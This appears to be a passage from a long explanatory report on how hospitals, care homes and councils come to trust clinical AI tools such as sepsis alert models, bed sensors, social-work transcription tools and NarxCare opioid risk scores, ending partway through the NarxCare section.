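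Kelly and colleagues ran into something similar when they installed Google's software at 12 London sites in 2023. It read new mammograms without affecting anyone's care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016, and at the two services that ran the sites it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, which lowered the software's rates to 6.7% and 10%. If the software had been used in care, arbitrators would have had to do a lot of work to reject the extra flags. Their rejections would have hidden some of the problem, so the final recall rate alone would not have shown where it lay.

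Software updates make this a continuing problem. The developers of the PRAIM software changed its AI models three times during the study. Lång and colleagues plan to store the MASAI mammograms so that they can run new software versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to each woman. This will show the new software's own errors but not how radiologists will respond to its scores, so a programme that installs an update will still have to monitor how its radiologists use it.

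## Sepsis alerts: how the hospital changes the result

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's overreaction to an infection damages its own organs. Patients may need treatment within hours, whereas a mammogram can wait a few days for a second reading. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, at least 1.7 million adults in the United States develop sepsis each year and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital. Each hour of delay in treatment can reduce survival by 8%. Antibiotics and fluids help, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many less dangerous illnesses.

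Many hospitals use software that calculates the risk of sepsis from patients' electronic records and sends an alert when the risk is high. Someone then has to see the alert, take it seriously enough to examine the patient, and order the treatment. The hospital decides who does this and what other work they have during that shift.

### From the record to the doctor

Suppose Martin, who is 70, comes to an emergency department with a bad cough and seems confused. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how Duke University Hospital in North Carolina handles such patients with a system called Sepsis Watch, which it launched in November 2018:

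1. Staff enter Martin's temperature, pulse and blood pressure in his record, and the laboratory adds his blood results.
2. The software calculates his risk of sepsis every hour and checks every five minutes whether he already meets the criteria for it.
3. If he meets them or his risk is high, a rapid-response nurse sees this on her tablet or phone. She also has urgent work elsewhere in the hospital.
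4. She phones the emergency doctor to discuss him.
5. The doctor decides whether to treat Martin for sepsis. If so, emergency staff carry out the treatment, and the nurse tracks whether they complete the steps due within three and six hours.

The hospital can change the result at each step. The first step depends on how quickly staff draw and test blood. A widely used sepsis model from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic record software, can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30.1% at another.

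At the second step, the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system in the same study would have needed a threshold of 14 out of 100, and another would have needed 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed many patients that a threshold of 14 would have caught.

Duke sent the alerts to its rapid-response nurses instead of front-line staff, because earlier alerts had worn out the front-line staff without improving outcomes. But the nurse can't start Martin's sepsis treatment herself, so she needs the training to judge whether he looks septic, the time to phone a doctor, and enough standing for a busy doctor to listen.

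### Three systems

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually measure such a model's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers found 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

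In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the test, gives one explanation for the tool's lower accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, and hospitals bill differently.

Duke built Sepsis Watch, which uses a deep learning model, for its own emergency department, and designed the software and the nurses' routine together. Sendak and colleagues describe how the hospital introduced it but don't report whether patients did better. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a later review, attributes better compliance with treatment guidelines to Sepsis Watch, but the review's compliance figures are from before the system started.

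Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the third system, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), and Bayesian Health sells it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports figures from two years at five hospitals. TREWS generated 31,591 alerts and flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed.

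The best-known result for TREWS comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. As Healthcare Dive explains, the study compared septic patients whose alerts a clinician had confirmed within three hours with those whose alerts nobody had confirmed by then. It did not compare hospitals with and without TREWS.

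Suppose Martin has a high fever and a doctor confirms his alert in 20 minutes, while a woman in the next bay has only vague confusion and waits five hours. If she dies, the delay may have killed her, or she may have had an illness that is harder to recognise and to survive. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem but not remove it. The study therefore supports answering alerts quickly more than it supports buying the software.

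Epic released a second version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Several health systems have adopted TREWS. One of them, Cleveland Clinic (2025), announced in September 2025 that thirteen of its hospitals were using the system and that it would extend it to more of its US hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record shows that the agency cleared the product on 30 April 2026 as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The clearance does not cover how well any particular hospital responds to the product's alerts.

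Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke's model on emergency patients at Summa Health, a community health system. This shows whether the model works elsewhere, but gives little evidence about whether Duke's use of nurses and phone calls would. Wong and colleagues note that TREWS and Sepsis Watch generally have higher reported accuracy than the second version of Epic's model.

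Comparing the three systems can't separate the effect of the software from that of the organisation, because they differ in many ways at once. The two successful systems were built with clinicians. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, contrasts TREWS with Epic's model and calls clinicians' involvement in the design a major contributing factor. But it also acknowledges that the two differ in training data, in what they predict and in how hospitals support them. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that even a single model's accuracy varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

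### The same software in nine hospitals

A better comparison looks at the same software in different hospitals. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues reported how Epic's first model performed at nine hospitals in one network, based on more than 800,000 patient encounters. Patel and colleagues list the results for each hospital.

| Hospital | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
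| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The same product was moderately useful at hospital C and close to guessing at hospital A, but this doesn't show that hospital C was better run. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. This may be because very sick patients can look septic when they aren't.

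Across the nine hospitals in the table, the correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is about −.80, so the sepsis rate accounts for roughly 64% of the variation in accuracy. Most of that comes from hospitals A and B. Among the other seven, the correlation is about −.21, and the sepsis rate accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Hospital H had less sepsis than hospital E, but its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.70 at hospital E. Cancer and other illnesses may explain that gap, or hospital H's staff may have recorded and tested patients differently.

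The sepsis rate also depends partly on what staff do. Under the definition Wong and colleagues use, a patient counts as septic only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics, so a hospital that tests more may record more sepsis.

Patients also differ within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95.1% of the clinical variables it examined were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% in intensive care. Scores based on fixed rules were less accurate where the signs they used were more weakly associated with sepsis.

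Differences between patients therefore probably explain much of the variation between the nine hospitals, though nobody can say exactly how much. But an AUROC measures only how accurate the scores were. Two hospitals with the same AUROC could still differ greatly in how soon a nurse sees the alert and a doctor starts antibiotics, which is where organisation should matter most.

### New software in the same hospitals

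Wong and colleagues made the reverse comparison, testing different software in the same hospitals. They studied 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had switched from Epic's first model to its second. The hospitals did not change their procedures, and the first model kept running in the background without sending alerts.

The second model was more accurate at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. The live alerts may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that define sepsis, which would make the second model look better than it was, but sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. This is good evidence that software matters a great deal, though the comparison doesn't fully isolate the software's effect, because each site had also tuned the second model on its own past patients.

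False alarms remained common, and the staff time needed to check them depends partly on the model's accuracy at each hospital. Suppose two hospitals each set the second model to catch 60% of sepsis cases. With the accuracy and sepsis rate that Wong and colleagues found at the University of Michigan, the model would flag about 190 of every 1,000 patients, and 25 of those flagged would have sepsis. With the figures from MetroHealth in Cleveland, it would flag about 50, of whom 11 would have sepsis. If a nurse takes ten minutes to check each flag, the first hospital needs about 32 hours of nursing time per 1,000 patients and the second about eight. A staffing plan that worked at MetroHealth would leave most of the flags at Michigan unchecked.

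### Making alerts acceptable to doctors

Staff who receive many false alarms stop answering them. The October 2026 commentary cites a health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023. It attributes the low rate to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model.

At Duke, rapid-response nurses acted as intermediaries between the software and the doctors. According to the review of Sepsis Watch, 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk. The nurses discussed each of these patients with a doctor, which makes about 21 conversations a day.

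Duke's clinical leaders had accepted a model that was harder to interpret because it performed better. The nurse who phones about Martin therefore can't say much about how the software calculated his score. She presumably has to find reasons in his record that a doctor would accept, such as falling blood pressure, and be ready for the doctor to say he has something other than sepsis.

Further work with the nurses also led the designers to change the software. An early version let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours, and its replacement kept every patient visible. Browne, Bakker and colleagues report in *Trust in Clinical AI* that the Duke team trained the nurses during the first two weeks of the pilot and met monthly with emergency department leaders. The committee in charge changed the workflow after a month of feedback. Browne and colleagues quote the team's conclusion that "trust in a technology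 is rooted in relationships".

A doctor at Duke could act on these calls without opening Sepsis Watch. If researchers surveyed her about her trust in the software, her answer might mostly reflect her opinion of the nurses. She might also start ignoring the calls if the hospital had people she had never met make them, even if the software stayed the same.

At Johns Hopkins, Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed hospital. None fully understood the model, but they didn't think an explanation of a particular alert would change their decisions. They trusted the system because they had seen it work, because colleagues or department heads recommended it, or because they knew how researchers had tested it. One said that using a tool means "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool", which is close to Nickel's view that a doctor trusts the developers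 through their software.

Doctors also wanted to check an alert against what they could see at the bedside. After early feedback, the developers delayed alerts until a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This probably made the alerts easier to accept, but it reduced the early warning that is their main purpose. Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. The clinicians suggested trial evidence, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after somebody had dismissed the alert.

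These interviews come from one hospital, where staff used the system heavily and had disliked the previous alert. One of the researchers is affiliated with Bayesian Health. The interviews show how these clinicians came to trust TREWS, but not that the same steps would work with a less accurate product.

### What good organisation can't fix

There is a strong case that the steps wouldn't work with a weak model. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, where staff used Epic's first model. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also left out scores from after staff had ordered a relevant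 test or treatment.

The first model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so a rising score could reflect a doctor's own suspicion. If Martin's doctor orders antibiotics and Martin's score then rises, a nurse who phones about it is telling the doctor what he already suspects.

Before any sign of treatment, the alerts caught 20% of sepsis cases, and only 5% of the patients flagged had sepsis. Even if nurses had checked every flag at once and doctors had always made the right decision, the alerts could not have given early warning of the other 80% of cases, and nurses would have checked about 20 patients for each case they found. More training or better relationships can't help patients the software never flags, unless staff notice them some other way.

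Organisation may still have an independent effect. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. Some of that reduction may come from the training and attention that usually accompany a new system, which would also help patients who never trigger an alert. If so, a hospital could get part of the benefit without the software, and should find out whether it already has.

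### When staff trust the tool because the hospital does

Most nurses can't test a model before they use it. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals at eight institutions. The interviews covered clinical AI in general, not sepsis alerts, and many participants were imagining future use. The participants wanted local testing, the hospital's approval and clear accountability.

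A senior cardiologist said that AI would have to prove itself "in our patients and in our hospital". The results from the nine American hospitals suggest that he is right. An infectious disease specialist explained that bacteria in Jordan resist different antibiotics than those in the United States, so advice based on American prescribing could be wrong there.

A senior oncology nurse said she would trust a tool if the people responsible for the hospital did, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm." Junior doctors were often more enthusiastic than senior ones, and one compared AI to a silent supervisor. But 17 of the 22 participants worried that AI could appear confident when it was wrong, and a surgeon thought a junior doctor might not feel able to question it.

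They also worried about accountability. A psychiatrist said that Jordanian law doesn't settle whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company is liable if a doctor follows bad advice. The cardiologist expected to take the blame whether he followed the AI or overruled it, much as Denise might for the lifting robot. American clinicians have similar worries. *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Choudhury, 2022) reports a survey of 265 of them, and some suggested that patients should sign a waiver before anyone uses AI in their care. A waiver might make clinicians more willing to use an alert, but it would leave Martin with less protection if the alert was wrong.

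The oncology nurse may trust the hospital, or she may only be complying. If she expects managers to have tested the tool and thinks they owe that testing to her and her patients, she trusts them. If she answers alerts only to protect herself, like the nurses whose ward manager could see who ignored a fall-risk score, she is complying. The records can look identical in both cases. Clinicians assessed 89% of TREWS alerts, but they could have done so because they had confidence in the system, felt a sense of duty, or wanted to clear the screen.

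Pressure can also come from outside the hospital. In the United States, a federal measure tracks whether hospitals complete recommended sepsis treatment on time, and Duke was doing poorly on it when the Sepsis Watch project began. A doctor who starts treatment after a nurse's call may do so because they believe Martin has sepsis, or because they don't want to be the reason the hospital misses a target. Some clinicians who used TREWS feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care even when a doctor disagreed, and that patients would receive treatment they didn't need.

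One way to tell trust from compliance would be to look at what staff do with doubtful alerts. Nurses who trust the hospital's testing but still use their own judgement should dismiss more alerts of the kinds that are usually false, while those who are only complying might send nearly every alert to the doctor because nobody will blame them for a needless call.

Relying on the hospital's approval is reasonable if the hospital has done the testing that the nurse can't do, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. A hospital may also have a financial interest in the tool it approves. Cleveland Clinic has invested in Bayesian Health, according to Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*. The investment doesn't make the clinic's judgement of TREWS wrong, but its nurses would have better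 grounds for trusting the alerts if it published how many cases the system misses, and how many false alarms it raises, in each of its hospitals.

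## Care homes, home care and social work: who answers for the system

Care homes usually lack the specialists who, in a large hospital, could test an alert before nurses rely on it. At night, only one or two staff may be awake on a corridor. Residents depend on the staff every day and can't easily move elsewhere, and their relatives may visit for only a few hours a month.

Suppose Joan, who is 86 and has dementia, lives in a care home that has put a sensor under her bed. Her son Peter lives 200 miles away. Amina, a care assistant, looks after the residents on Joan's corridor at night.

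### Four kinds of trust in aged care

Gilbert (2020), in *Conceptualising trust in aged care*, treats trust as a way of managing vulnerability and distinguishes four kinds. Joan's trust in Amina is interpersonal, Peter's trust in the home is organisational, and any trust he has in training and inspection is institutional. The fourth kind, public trust, is the general public's confidence in aged care, including the confidence of people who have never been inside a home.

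Gilbert, writing during a public inquiry into failures in Australian aged care, blames low public trust partly on media coverage and on a cycle of scandals, reviews and piecemeal reforms. The four kinds of trust can reinforce each other, but they can also conflict. For example, the home might try to reassure families and inspectors by making Amina log every visit on a tablet. If she makes 30 visits a night and each entry takes two minutes, she loses an hour she could have spent with residents. Peter gets a better record, but Amina has less time for Joan, who can't read it. Gilbert therefore argues that measures to rebuild trust in organisations and institutions should make it easier for residents, families and staff to trust each other.

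Trust in a care home can also differ from trust in its staff. Peter may trust the home because it did well in an inspection, while Joan is afraid of one of the night staff. Joan has better evidence, but Peter is the one who can complain or move her.

### What staff and relatives say they trust

Neves, Omori and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating artificial intelligence in care homes*, interviewed 18 care staff, advocates and AI developers in Australia. Most liked the idea of combining people and technology. But the developers lacked experience of the homes' day-to-day work, which influenced their designs. Care staff knew less about AI or were more critical of the conditions in which homes would use it, and this affected how far they trusted it. Some interviewees associated "warm" care with humans and "cold" care with technology.

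A developer who has never worked a night shift may assume that somebody is always free to answer an alert. Staff who distrust the product may therefore doubt that its developer understands their work, and better accuracy figures would not remove that doubt.

Groeneveld, Dekkers and colleagues (2025), in *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care*, studied a similar technology in older people's own homes. Sensors detect movement and the opening of doors, and software learns the person's routine and notifies carers when that routine changes. The researchers interviewed 22 people (5 family or other informal carers, 10 care professionals, and 7 managers and advisers) at two Dutch care organisations, one of which already used such a system.

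Relatives valued the reassurance. After their mother fell several times, one family decided to add sensors to the care from nurses and relatives. They trusted the combination, with the sensors as an extra safety net. A nurse had good reason for some confidence in the system because it had twice helped her team catch a bladder infection early by showing that someone was going to the toilet more often.

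However, one nurse wondered who would go when a notification arrived, "is it the daughter or son, or is it us". When an outside care centre dealt with a notification, the home care team heard nothing back and spent time working out what had happened. Another nurse said she had to visit people whose alarms she was almost certain were false, while clients with urgent needs waited. A relative whose system broke down got advice by phone from the supplier, but wanted someone to come and repair it.

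One of the organisations' technology experts thought the product could be good even if a client made it useless by unplugging it. This may be a fair way to judge a manufacturer, but a sensor that stops working whenever someone with dementia unplugs it is not reliable in that person's home. Somebody has to notice that the signal has stopped, or relatives will take the silence to mean that all is well.

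In the organisation category, Groeneveld and colleagues found only obstacles, such as too few staff to interpret the data or too little support in using it. The interviewers worked for the two organisations, which may have made some staff less frank. Nobody interviewed the older people living with the sensors.

*Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* covers three Canadian care homes that tried a bed sensor like Joan's. The researchers surveyed staff, held four focus groups and interviewed one more manager. In the survey, 88% found the dashboard easy to understand and 64% thought the sensor helped keep residents safe, but only 54% trusted its notifications. Judging by the percentages, about 25 people answered. Of these, 76% worked at the home with the largest and longest-running installation, where the introduction had gone well, so staff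 in an average home might well trust the notifications less.

Much of the distrust had little to do with the sensor's software. The devices overloaded one home's Wi-Fi, so alerts arrived late. Housekeepers knocked sensors out of position when they moved beds. Readings were also wrong for one very light resident and for two residents who shared a bed. At the home with the least training and nobody to lead the project, staff never learned to use all the functions, and the home removed the sensors after a month. Assistants who learn to distrust late alerts still depend on the home to pay for better Wi-Fi and train the housekeepers.

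A manager said families were impressed that staff could watch over residents without waking them. The researchers did not ask the families or residents themselves, and did not measure falls.

*Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care* (Oh, Parker Oliver and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 family caregivers of American hospice patients with dementia and small-group discussions with nine hospice staff. The researchers asked mainly about possible uses of AI, so the answers show what people expect to trust rather than how they behave.

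Many caregivers wanted to know who was behind a tool. One asked whether a reputable company ran it or "some Joe Schmo sitting in his basement". Another said that if the hospice team presented a tool as a valuable resource, she would trust the team, because they had almost given it their "seal of approval". As with the Jordanian oncology nurse, the team's approval is a good reason for trust only if somebody has tested the tool. One staff member said she would want a trial showing that it saved time and satisfied patients.

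Two caregivers wanted a human to confirm any judgement the AI made about their relative's condition. People with dementia sometimes say strange things, and one staff member feared that software that listens to conversations would take such a remark as evidence of abuse.

### The assistants who check the systems

The person who checks the AI's output is often someone like Amina. In *The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Sucharitrak, a nursing assistant in the United States, analysed 65 sources on AI and related technology in long-term care. The country has more than 500,000 nursing assistants, who provide up to 90% of direct care, such as washing, dressing and feeding residents.

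Assistants start the recordings, supply the data, answer the alerts and correct mistakes. But managers and suppliers choose the system and its settings, and assistants have no licence to overrule its clinical interpretations. Sucharitrak argues that having a person supervise an automated system, a "human in the loop", is a weak safeguard if that person has neither the training nor the authority to intervene. In a Swedish survey Sucharitrak cites, only 52.1% of assistant nurses had received training in the technology they used for care.

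Checking AI output also takes time that evaluations tend to leave out. A program that drafts care notes saves a care assistant some writing, but she has to read the draft. If she can't correct a mistake in it, the mistake stays in the record and may influence later decisions about the resident.

Researchers have rarely measured how these systems affect falls, pressure injuries or hospital admissions in connection with assistants' work. According to Sucharitrak, they have mostly judged monitoring systems by the alerts they produce, and note-taking systems by the time they save. The English pilots of acoustic monitoring did count falls, but without a comparison group. For home care, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only 16 studies that met its criteria among 3,254 records. Most of those studies were at an early stage,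 and the review concludes that they don't support broad claims that the technology works in routine care.

Sucharitrak's account of the nursing assistant's position is plausible but needs more direct evidence. Few of its sources studied nursing assistants separately from other staff, and one person did all the analysis. Assistants in other countries may also have more authority than those in the United States.

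### When an assistant misses an alert

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if they had little control over the failure. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In her account, blaming the human protects the system and the reputation of those responsible for it.

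Suppose Joan gets out of bed at 2.10 one night and the sensor sends an alert. Amina is washing another resident, whom she can't safely leave. She reaches Joan at 2.35 and finds her on the floor with a broken hip. The log shows that Amina took 25 minutes to respond, which makes her look too slow.

The home's own figures might support a different conclusion. If the corridor has 30 alerts in a ten-hour night and each takes Amina six minutes, she spends three hours answering them. If they arrive at random times, about nine will come while she is already answering another, even before counting her other work. With a second assistant, only about one alert a night would arrive while both were busy. If the home kept one assistant but halved the alerts by getting rid of false ones, about two of the remaining 15 would arrive while she was busy.

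Like Denise with the lifting robot, Amina didn't choose these conditions, or the cut in scheduled rounds that came with the sensor. If the home dismisses her and changes nothing else, her replacement will face the same nine clashes a night.

Elish's idea doesn't excuse every mistake by front-line staff. If Amina had muted her handset to get some sleep, she would deserve much of the blame. A reasonable test is whether a careful assistant with the same workload would have reached Joan in time. If not, investigators should look at whoever set the workload.

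### AI note-taking in social work

Social workers have more authority than care assistants, including the power to rewrite whatever a machine drafts. Many British councils now give them AI transcription tools, which record a conversation with a client and turn it into official notes. Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 councils were using one such tool in 2025.

Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the effects of data and AI on society. The institute studied 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026). It conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers.

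Many of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and some could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years. The institute's researcher Oliver Bruff described both these benefits and the tools' errors in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* One tool recorded suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned. Others put the wrong people's names in records, or filled records with details about the weather and pets when the important matter was that a child's parents were fighting. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

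The social worker whose client had supposedly expressed suicidal thoughts found the error before it reached the council's system, but other errors got through. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker who had seen a child's file that still contained wrong names and someone's talk about their cat, because a colleague hadn't proofread the notes properly.

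Nobody told the institute that such errors remained in their own records, but several people worried about their colleagues' records. This is what one would expect if people know only about the mistakes they catch. The interviews show that errors reach official files, but not how often. They also don't establish that AI-assisted notes are worse than those an overworked social worker would write unaided, and Parker acknowledges that they may be as good or better.

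Councils make the social worker responsible for checking the notes, but there is little agreement on what a proper check involves. Some social workers took two minutes to look for obvious mistakes, while others went through the notes line by line and saved no time. Managers were under pressure to show savings, and one wanted to know whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one.

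If the tool saves an hour of writing and a careful check takes 40 minutes, the real saving is 20 minutes. A manager who fills the whole hour with another visit leaves the social worker no time to check the result, though the social worker remains responsible for it. Parker argues that councils should protect time for checking. Even a careful check could miss a slight but persistent gender bias in the summaries, which would be harder to notice than an invented fact.

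Social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors introduced by the software. Bruff said it was unclear whether the social worker, several parties or even the company that built the underlying model should be responsible for a wrong decision based on such an error. The crumple zone fits this case less well than Amina's. A social worker who took part in the conversation can recognise an invented remark about suicide, so it seems fair to expect her to remove it. It is much less fair to blame her for a bias that only a comparison of thousands of notes would reveal, or for a hurried check if her caseload left no time for a better one.

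Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland tries to support individual staff in checking the tool's output. Its director of social work, Stephen Morgan, told the same webinar that social workers must edit every note and take ownership of it, and that their managers add further checks. The council trained 1,100 staff but let them decide whether to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. Morgan said the purpose was to improve social work, not to increase caseloads.

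### What clients are told

Dumfries and Galloway gives children and families leaflets about the tool. But councils have little standard guidance, and some social workers described a "grey area" over whether children could meaningfully consent to a recording. Some children had bad memories of recorded police interviews. Other social workers avoided using the tools with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia. Some councils ban the tools in statutory work (work the law requires of them), so a family's experience depends partly on where it lives.

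The institute recommends that councils list their AI tools in a public register. This would help clients and courts recognise when AI might have written part of a record, although few clients are likely to check it before a meeting.

Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, tested how much the human check matters to people outside the profession. They surveyed 1,127 carers in England and analysed 1,102 responses. Each carer read about Alex, whose mobility problems led to an assessment by a social worker. The carers were randomly assigned to read that the social worker typed the notes, used an AI summary after checking and correcting it, or used an AI summary without checking it. They then rated the fairness of the process from 1 to 5.

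| The process… | Typed notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |

Typed notes and checked AI notes did not differ significantly on six of the nine measures. Checked AI notes did worse on privacy, on treating Alex as a person and on collecting only the necessary information. Unchecked AI notes did much worse on nearly every measure.

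The carers' approval therefore depended heavily on knowing that Alex's social worker had corrected the summary. Real clients can't see that check. They know at most that somebody is supposed to do it, and can't tell whether that person read the summary carefully or glanced at it for two minutes.

Many carers commented that the person being assessed should consent to the recording and be able to correct the summary. This seems a good proposal, because the client was in the room and knows what they meant. It would help less with a young child or someone like Joan, who would need another person to read the summary for them.

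### Does trusting the organisation protect residents?

There is a good case that Peter should direct his trust and his questions at the home, because it sets the rota, buys the sensor, pays for the Wi-Fi and will still be there after Amina leaves. The Canadian homes had different experiences with the same sensor, and their staff attributed much of the difference to training and leadership. That is only moderate evidence, because one home tried the sensor for a month and another had used it for more than two years.

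The main objection is that an organisation can spread responsibility until nobody holds it. After Joan's fall, the supplier might show that the sensor sent the alert on time. The manager might reply that she followed the company's staffing formula, and the company might say that its managers are free to ask for more staff. All of this could be true, and still nobody would have to explain to Peter why one assistant was covering the whole corridor. The Dutch nurse who didn't know whether a son, a daughter or a colleague would answer a notification had the same problem before anything went wrong.

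The objection is right about homes that divide up the work without deciding who answers for each part. But a home can decide who takes over an alert when Amina is busy, who must repair a silent sensor and how quickly, and who judges whether one assistant is enough. Whatever legal duties the company has, these decisions give Peter someone to ask.

The person who answers for missed alerts should have the power to add staff, bring back the rounds or switch the system off. Managers in the Canadian study wanted a "champion" with time set aside to help colleagues use the sensors. This is sensible for training, but if the home also holds the champion responsible for missed alerts and gives her no say over staffing, she replaces Amina as the crumple zone.

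Peter's trust could even make Joan less safe if it leads him to ask fewer questions. He could ask the home how many alerts last month went unanswered for more than five minutes, who looked into them and what changed. If the manager can tell him, he has some reason to trust the home. Hearing only that the sensor is very accurate and the night staff are very kind would give him reasons to trust the sensor and Amina, but not the home, which sets the rota.

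## Opioid risk scores: relying on an institution one distrusts

Peter can question the manager of Joan's care home and look for another home if the answers are bad. A patient in severe pain may be unable to question their provider or look for another one.

Suppose Laura, who is 45, takes an opioid every day for pain after a failed back operation. Her clinic has few permanent doctors, so whoever is on duty writes her prescription, and she often tries several pharmacies before one has the drug in stock. One night the pain gets much worse and she goes to the emergency department. The doctor looks at a number on his screen and tells her he can't give her any opioids.

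In many American hospitals, the opioid risk score would come from NarxCare, a product of Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health). It draws on prescription drug monitoring programs, state databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense to each patient. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* explains that these databases grew in response to the opioid epidemic, and that prescribers, dispensers and law enforcement could use them. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare.

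### How NarxCare scores a patient

NarxCare produces two kinds of score. Narx Scores compare a patient's exposure to narcotics, sedatives and stimulants with that of other people in the state's database. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual v2.0* (2024) explains how the software calculates the narcotics score:

1. It counts the patient's prescribers, pharmacies and doses, and the days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlap. It does this for the last two months, six months, year and two years.
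2. It converts each count to a rank from 0 to 99 and averages the ranks over the four periods.
3. It takes a weighted average of the results, in which doses count for half.
4. It adds a final digit for the number of active prescriptions.

In the manual's example, a patient with 15 prescribers and 6 pharmacies in a year scores 632. If one doctor and one pharmacy had supplied the same drugs, the score would be about 352, based on the manual's sample tables. So a large part of Laura's score could come from which doctors were on duty at her clinic and which pharmacies had her drugs in stock. Bamboo acknowledges that a patient may have many prescribers simply because several doctors staff the same clinic.

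The second kind, the Overdose Risk Score, compares the patient with people who died of unintentional overdoses. The current version has ten inputs, of which these carry the most weight:

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Past treatment with medicines for opioid addiction | 30.4% |
| High-risk prescriptions in the past year | 18.9% |
| Male gender | 15.8% |
| Number of pharmacies in the past year | 10.1% |
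| Age | up to 6.3% |

The manual describes a 56-year-old man who scores 320 out of 999 after a single testosterone prescription, because of his age and gender.

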